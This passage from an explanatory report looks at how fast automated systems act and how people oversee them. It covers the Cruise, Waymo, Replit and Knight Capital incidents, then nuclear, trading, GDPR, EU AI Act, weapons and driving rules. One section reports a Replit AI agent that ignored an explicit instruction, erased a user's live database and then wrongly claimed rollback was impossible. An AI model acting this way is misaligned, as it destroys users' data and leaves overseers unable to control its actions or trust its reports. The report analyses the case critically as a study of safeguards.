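After a collision, the car could either make an emergency stop or pull over to the edge of the road. Pulling over was meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition, away from traffic. The software selected pulling over because it had wrongly recorded a side impact. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the laser sensors used to locate the impact could detect only her raised leg. The car was already in the lane nearest the edge, but a map error kept the software from treating that lane as a place to stop.

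Nobody could have reviewed the car's decision to pull over, because the car was stationary for only a twentieth of a second and was already moving again when remote staff connected. It stopped early only because the trapped woman's body made a wheel slip, which triggered a separate fallback for vehicle faults. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should have stayed still until remote staff gave it permission to move. On a street with a 25 mph limit, waiting a few extra seconds would have mattered little to other drivers. Exponent likewise concluded that an alert human driver would have checked what had happened before driving on. In November 2023 Cruise recalled its software because, according to NHTSA, the cars could pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still. The new rule to stay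 still still needs exceptions, for example on railway crossings.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have missed her if it had ordered braking the instant she landed in its lane, which no human driver could have done. Koopman thinks the software should have recognised the danger earlier. It was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the impact the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would cross the car's path.

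News of the dragging spread slowly inside Cruise. One remote worker later reported seeing the pedestrian on the hood, and another had seen the car pulling over. Yet shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. An engineer posted the first company-wide message about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

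### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they drove through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the software sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for an answer. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution during its early operations.

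Waymo (2026) gave this timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic lights began to fail at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its rides and sped up its efforts to park cars or return them to the depot.

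Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the software recorded as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled cars, apparently confusing stops with cars.

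People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and emergency crews moved at least two of them. SFCTA also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Some of the waiting cars also blocked other Waymo cars. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a remote worker may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

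Waymo's remote staff would struggle with any problem that affected many cars at once. Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. If 5% of the cars sent requests for help at the same moment, there would be 150 requests, more than two per worker. Waits rise steeply as requests approach the staff's capacity, as the earlier queue calculations showed.

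Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. Marking the area would probably have helped more, because it could have prevented the backlog, while an alert at 5 p.m. could have saved at most 55 minutes. But the 7,000 crossings don't show that the cars can cross safely without confirmation, because remote workers confirmed some of them.

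Regulators and politicians had trouble getting details. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars at a state conference in January, citing trade secrets. The company released its count of stops three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would add capacity to respond faster. City officials said Waymo had been unacceptably slow to respond to emergency services and city staff, taking almost an hour in one case. Later that month, Senator Markey's office (2026) published an investigation of remote assistance across the industry, which found that safety practices varied widely and companies disclosed little about them.

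Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. That argument became harder to defend in July 2026, after its cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. A fix designed for power cuts may not help with crowds and closed streets. The mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

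### An AI agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit and describing the project in public posts. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that erased his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

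Lemkin found out only after the agent had run the command. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked. His account is unusually detailed because he posted the agent's replies, but they are weak evidence of why it ran the command. A language model can produce a plausible explanation without a reliable record of what caused its behaviour, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback.

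Lemkin's instruction was clear, although unclear permission contributes to many accidents with agents. It failed because it existed only as text in the agent's conversation and instructions, while the database still accepted the agent's commands. Having Lemkin approve each command might have helped if he had recognised the dangerous one, but the experiments with Claude Code's users suggest that people often don't.

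Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases. He also announced a mode in which users could plan changes with the agent without letting it change the code. Separating the databases is the stronger protection. The agent should also be unable to delete the backups, since one mistaken command could otherwise destroy them along with the data.

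### Comparing the causes

| Case | Main cause | Time available to limit the loss | Change most likely to have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Wrong classification | About one minute | Working identification signals and narrower criteria |
| Knight Capital | No cap on total loss | 45 minutes, at about $10 million a minute | A limit that blocks new orders |
| Cruise | Harmful fallback | A twentieth of a second before the car moved again | Staying still until someone has checked |
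| Waymo | Overloaded escalation | 55 minutes from the surge in requests to the suspension | Fewer requests for confirmation in a known power cut |
| Replit | Permission stated but not enforced | None once the command ran | No access to live data |

These labels simplify the cases. The Cruise car selected a harmful fallback because it had misclassified the impact, and Knight's engineers made the firm's loss worse with a repair meant to contain it.

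In every case, information that could have reduced the loss was available somewhere in the organisation or its equipment but did not reach the part that acted. Other coalition units had a wider view of the aircraft near the Patriot battery. One of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, while another kept sending them. A camera on the Cruise car showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. Waymo could have known about the power cut hours before its cars flooded remote staff with requests. Lemkin's instruction reached the agent but placed no restriction on the database. A human reviewer would have helped little in these cases without the missing information.

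Whether to stop and wait when in doubt depends on whether the loss grows during the wait, so the cases do not support a general rule of waiting. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and it would have spared the Cruise pedestrian from being dragged. But Waymo's cars caused gridlock by waiting, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute while its engineers looked for the fault before disconnecting the software.

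A cap works before anyone knows the cause of the fault. Knight's engineers misunderstood the fault while it was happening, but a limit on the total position would have stopped the orders anyway. Waymo could similarly suspend new rides in a district automatically when, say, 20 cars there have waited more than two minutes for an answer. A cap would not have helped the Tornado's crew, because the first missile did all the harm.

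### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports rarely give a rate. The Cruise crash was the company's first pedestrian injury in about five million miles, but a single event is compatible with a rate anywhere from one injury in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The Patriot reports are unusual because they also count successful engagements. They show that 18% of engagements were against allies, but not how likely a battery would be to fire on an allied aircraft in its range.

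Reports of failures also omit the losses that fast automation prevented. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. A slower procedure might have saved the two allied aircraft but let a missile through. Similarly, if a trading firm's automatic limit stops faulty software after one second, the loss is small and an investigation is unlikely to be published. Studying only published cases would make automatic limits look less common and less effective than they are.

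Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter. At the time, Knight's staff would have had to pick out the 97 emails from the other automated messages they received. If similar emails arrived on many ordinary mornings, a rule to stop trading whenever they appeared might have caused many needless halts.

The people providing the information often have an interest in how it looks. Cruise paid for the investigations of its crash, and Waymo supplied the count of its own stops. Comparing accounts helps. For example, SFCTA's figure of 63 retrievals closely matches the 4% of stops that Waymo said its cars had not resolved by themselves. Lemkin's case has no comparable outside investigation.

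Operators could fill some of these gaps by recording every time a limit or fallback takes effect, even when nothing goes wrong afterwards. If a trading firm's order limit stopped its software 40 times in a year, engineers could check how many of those stops prevented a loss and how many blocked legitimate orders. The firm would then have an estimate of its false alarms and a much larger sample of faults than its accidents alone provide.

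## What laws and technical standards require

American trading rules already required the kind of order limit that Knight Capital lacked. Nuclear standards require machines to respond first and limit how soon a plant may rely on people. European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions afterwards. Rules on weapons and driverless cars mostly govern design and testing.

### When a nuclear plant may depend on its operators

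Nuclear plant designers have to show that a plant can withstand certain accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. In that analysis, they can't normally count on operators to act until a minimum time has passed. Any response needed sooner has to be automatic.

The usual minimum in Europe is 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, describes a calculation with four steps:

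1. Engineers work out the latest time at which a safety system must start.
2. They estimate how long operators need to notice the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, erring on the slow side.
3. They treat the operators as ready to act at that time or 30 minutes after the alarm, whichever is later.
4. They add the time needed to carry out the action. If the result is later than the time in step 1, the plant can't depend on the operators.

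Suppose an emergency pump must start within 40 minutes of the alarm, and operators need 12 minutes to understand the fault and five more to start the pump. With those five minutes counted from minute 30, the operators finish at minute 35, so the design may rely on them. If the pump had to start within 25 minutes, it would have to start automatically, even though the operators could probably start it in 17.

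ONR explains that mistakes are most likely just after an accident begins, when many alarms sound and operators don't yet understand the situation. Under the rule, designers must build safety systems that can run unaided through that period, for example by storing enough cooling water. The 30-minute figure is not based on measurements of how long operators take.

WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, starts the 30 minutes when the accident begins, and ONR starts it when the operators receive the alarm. If sensors take three minutes to detect the fault, WENRA's version leaves the operators 27 minutes. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane.

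During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system early or try to repair one that has failed. The design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly to a signal. This protects against hasty mistakes, but it is risky if the signal is false. If emergency cooling starts needlessly at full power, water can fill part of the reactor's pressure system and make a valve stick open. Operators have a few minutes to prevent this, possibly fewer than ten, according to an estimate in an industry paper that the American nuclear regulator commented on (NRC, 2008).

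### The American standard for operator response times

The American standard is ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) reaffirmed the current 2019 edition in October 2024.

An early draft of the standard describes a method that works backwards from the moment when the plant must be under control. The designer subtracts the time the equipment needs to take effect, then the time operators need to carry out the action. The time left after the alarm must be at least as long as a set margin, which allows operators to recover from the initial stress, diagnose the fault and plan. Bott and Haas report in the industry paper *Safety Related Operator Action* that a 1976 draft set this margin at 10 minutes for more common accidents and 20 minutes for rarer, more severe ones. They also report that the standard allows at least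 one minute for each separate manipulation.

Suppose the plant must restore cooling within 25 minutes of a severe accident. The alarm sounds after one minute, the operators need three minutes to work three switches, and the pump takes two minutes to have an effect. The operators must therefore begin by minute 20. With a 20-minute margin between the alarm and their first action, they can't begin until minute 21, so the pump has to start automatically.

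The margins had little evidence behind them. Bott and Haas found that designers had often used a "ten-minute rule" with no written basis, and that the committee drafting the standard knew it lacked the data to justify its figures. According to ACRS's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety advised in 1995 against using the standard to decide which actions to automate, because the technical basis was not available for review.

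The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, relying instead on better training and procedures. Some American plants therefore depend on operators much sooner than the European practice normally allows. The industry paper lists several approved actions that operators must take in under 15 minutes, such as shutting down the reactor manually in certain emergencies.

The NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997) warns that operators cannot replace the automatic protection of safety limits. It describes a change at the Salem plant that gave operators 11.3 minutes to switch the source of emergency cooling water after a small pipe break. The NRC found too little evidence that they could do this in the worst case, when a particular valve failed to close. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and the timed tests left out the extra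 steps it would require.

The main argument for automating the first few minutes is that operators are less reliable then. NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* describes a 1982 analysis that assumed automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On those figures, operators fail 100 times as often as automatic controls at first and 10 times as often later. The NRC called the uncertainties in the analysis very large.

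### Automatic limits on trading

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and requires brokers to run automatic checks on each order before it reaches the market. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange unchecked. The checks must block an order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, that has an unreasonable price or size, or that appears to be a duplicate. The broker must generally control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

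The limit on the total matters because a faulty program can do great harm with orders that each look normal. Suppose a program sends 100 orders a second, each to buy $5,000 of shares. Every order would pass a size check, but a $10 million limit on the total would stop the program after 20 seconds. The rule lets brokers choose their own limit, and one set far too high gives little protection.

The EU rule, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, also requires limits on orders. It adds a requirement for "kill functionality", which means a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one source without stopping the rest. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

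Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have already happened. If an alert takes five seconds and a person takes another 30 to respond, the program in the example will have sent 3,500 orders worth $17.5 million. The EU rule therefore also requires an automatic control to limit losses before a person can respond. It disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, until a designated person turns it back on.

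Exchanges can also give everyone more time by pausing trading. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two pauses don't apply late in the day. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% pause took effect four times in March 2020. Individual stocks also have price bands, based on their average price over the previous five minutes. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

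A market-wide pause gives every trader more time to respond, which no single firm can do. It would not have prevented Knight Capital's losses, because one firm can lose a large sum without the whole market falling by 7%. A badly chosen threshold can also make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause at 5% and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had reason to sell before trading halted. The full-day halt took effect on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system.

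### The right to challenge an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone using personal data. The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, as when a bank's software refuses a loan. It does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

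Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Under these exceptions, Article 22 doesn't require human review before a decision takes effect. A bank can refuse a loan in a second and have an employee reconsider the refusal the next day. Later review works well if a correction can still repair most of the harm, but it does little for someone who has already lost a home. It also depends on people knowing that a machine made the decision, and the EDPS notes that they may not.

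A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

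### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to ignore, override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Recital 73, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that the systems themselves cannot override.

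These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Credit scoring, decisions about welfare benefits | December 2, 2027 |
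| AI in products covered by Annex I | Lifts, medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems was ready, and it covers quality management. Developers therefore still had no harmonised standard for showing that people can oversee a system effectively.

Many of the fastest systems fall outside Article 14. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws and doesn't cover military systems. Its list of high-risk uses excludes software that detects financial fraud, and a program used only for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component. The 2026 regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems whose developers intend them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The developers of two similar systems could therefore have different obligations if one describes its product as a safety device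 and the other as a convenience.

### What counts as oversight

Under the wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, oversight could mean approving each decision, being able to stop the system, or reviewing its results afterwards. The stop button fits the second meaning, and the power to reverse an output allows for the third. The Act clearly requires approval of each decision only when a system identifies people by their biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

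The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) prefers oversight while a system is running, because a person can then intervene before an output takes effect. Its paper doesn't offer a legal interpretation, but if courts defined oversight this way, nobody could oversee a car's decision to brake, because it takes effect too quickly for a person to intervene. The EDPS also calls for safeguards that halt or modify a system's actions in conditions the system can't handle, and treats human oversight as only one of several protections.

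Having a person approve each decision can prevent harm, but it often fails even when there is plenty of time. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but their targets were based on how many they issued, and many notices went out without proper review. The EDPS also cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones.

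The power to stop a system only helps if the person who has it is paying attention. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver could have braked, but investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone.

Sometimes a person can only review results afterwards, which can protect the next person affected but not the first. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that nobody can check in real time whether a fast computer is following its rules correctly, and that a person can only judge, at a higher level, whether its decisions are acceptable.

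The time available for a decision should determine which kind of oversight a rule requires. Human approval makes sense for a welfare decision that can wait a week, and a stop button makes sense for a trading program that sends orders all day. Neither offers real control over a single decision that takes half a second, so the rule should instead require tested limits and a review of results. The European Data Protection Supervisor lists four conditions for effective oversight: a way to intervene, enough information, the authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. It separately asks organisations to give reviewers enough time, which is impossible when decisions are this fast.

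### Autonomous weapons

US Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The January 2023 edition requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to use the weapon, so a person need not approve each target.

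The directive applies that judgment by requiring the weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Senior defence officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

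Some defences against incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers weapons that protect a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must still supervise the weapon, and its targets must be equipment rather than people. The exemption is reasonable because everyone on a ship could die while the crew waited for approval. But restricting targets to equipment doesn't protect people if the computer mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, as Patriot's did in 2003. The directive still requires realistic testing of these weapons, and the tests should include friendly aircraft.

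### Automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on highways but keep a driver as a backup. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, then up to 130 km/h from January 2023. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least 10 seconds before starting a manoeuvre to stop safely, unless a severe failure requires it to start sooner. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, but slightly less than a typical driver needs to regain steady control. If a crash is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

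The regulation also gives engineers a way to calculate which crashes the car should avoid. In one model, another vehicle cuts into the car's lane, and a competent and careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes hard. The car must avoid any crash that this driver could avoid. At 108 km/h, the driver would travel about 35 metres before starting to brake, so an automated car that reacts faster has some margin if it recognises the danger.

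The global rules that UN members adopted in 2026 extend to cars with no driver. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, present a documented argument with evidence that the car is safe, and monitor and report on its performance in use. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it must have a fallback that brings it to a minimal risk condition. Countries have six months to object before a new UN regulation takes effect. Each country decides whether to allow driverless cars on its roads.

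### Shared requirements and missing error rates

Most of these rules require limits set in advance, records, a way to stop the system, and a person or company responsible for it. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and UN Regulation 157 requires cars to record when the automation starts, ends or prompts the driver to take over. Article 22 of the GDPR is the main exception, because it gives people a remedy but doesn't limit what the system may do before they use it.

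The person responsible for an AI agent can be hard to identify, especially when agents from several companies work together. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person. Software would check the agent's limits at the time of each action, and the responsible person could revoke its authority. The register would help identify who should pay for harm, but it wouldn't show how often an agent makes mistakes.

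None of the trading, AI, weapons or driving rules described here sets a maximum overall error rate. Brokers must have controls that are "reasonably designed", and weapons must allow "appropriate" human judgment. The AI Act requires developers to declare the accuracy of high-risk systems but sets no general minimum. Regulation 157 comes closer, since its model driver gives a clear result for each situation, but it sets no limit on how often a car may fail across all the situations it meets.

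Regulators have good reasons not to set a single maximum error rate for all automated decisions. A tolerable rate for refusing loans would be far too high for firing missiles, and no developer could prove a rate of one in a billion by testing before release. But without any limit, a company can meet every procedural requirement and still release a system that makes too many mistakes. Regulators could instead require each operator to state the rates of misses and false alarms it considers acceptable, give evidence for those rates, and report when the system exceeds them.

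Courts may have to decide after an accident whether the precautions were good enough. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Blycha and colleagues describe the lawsuit as a test of what counts as adequate.
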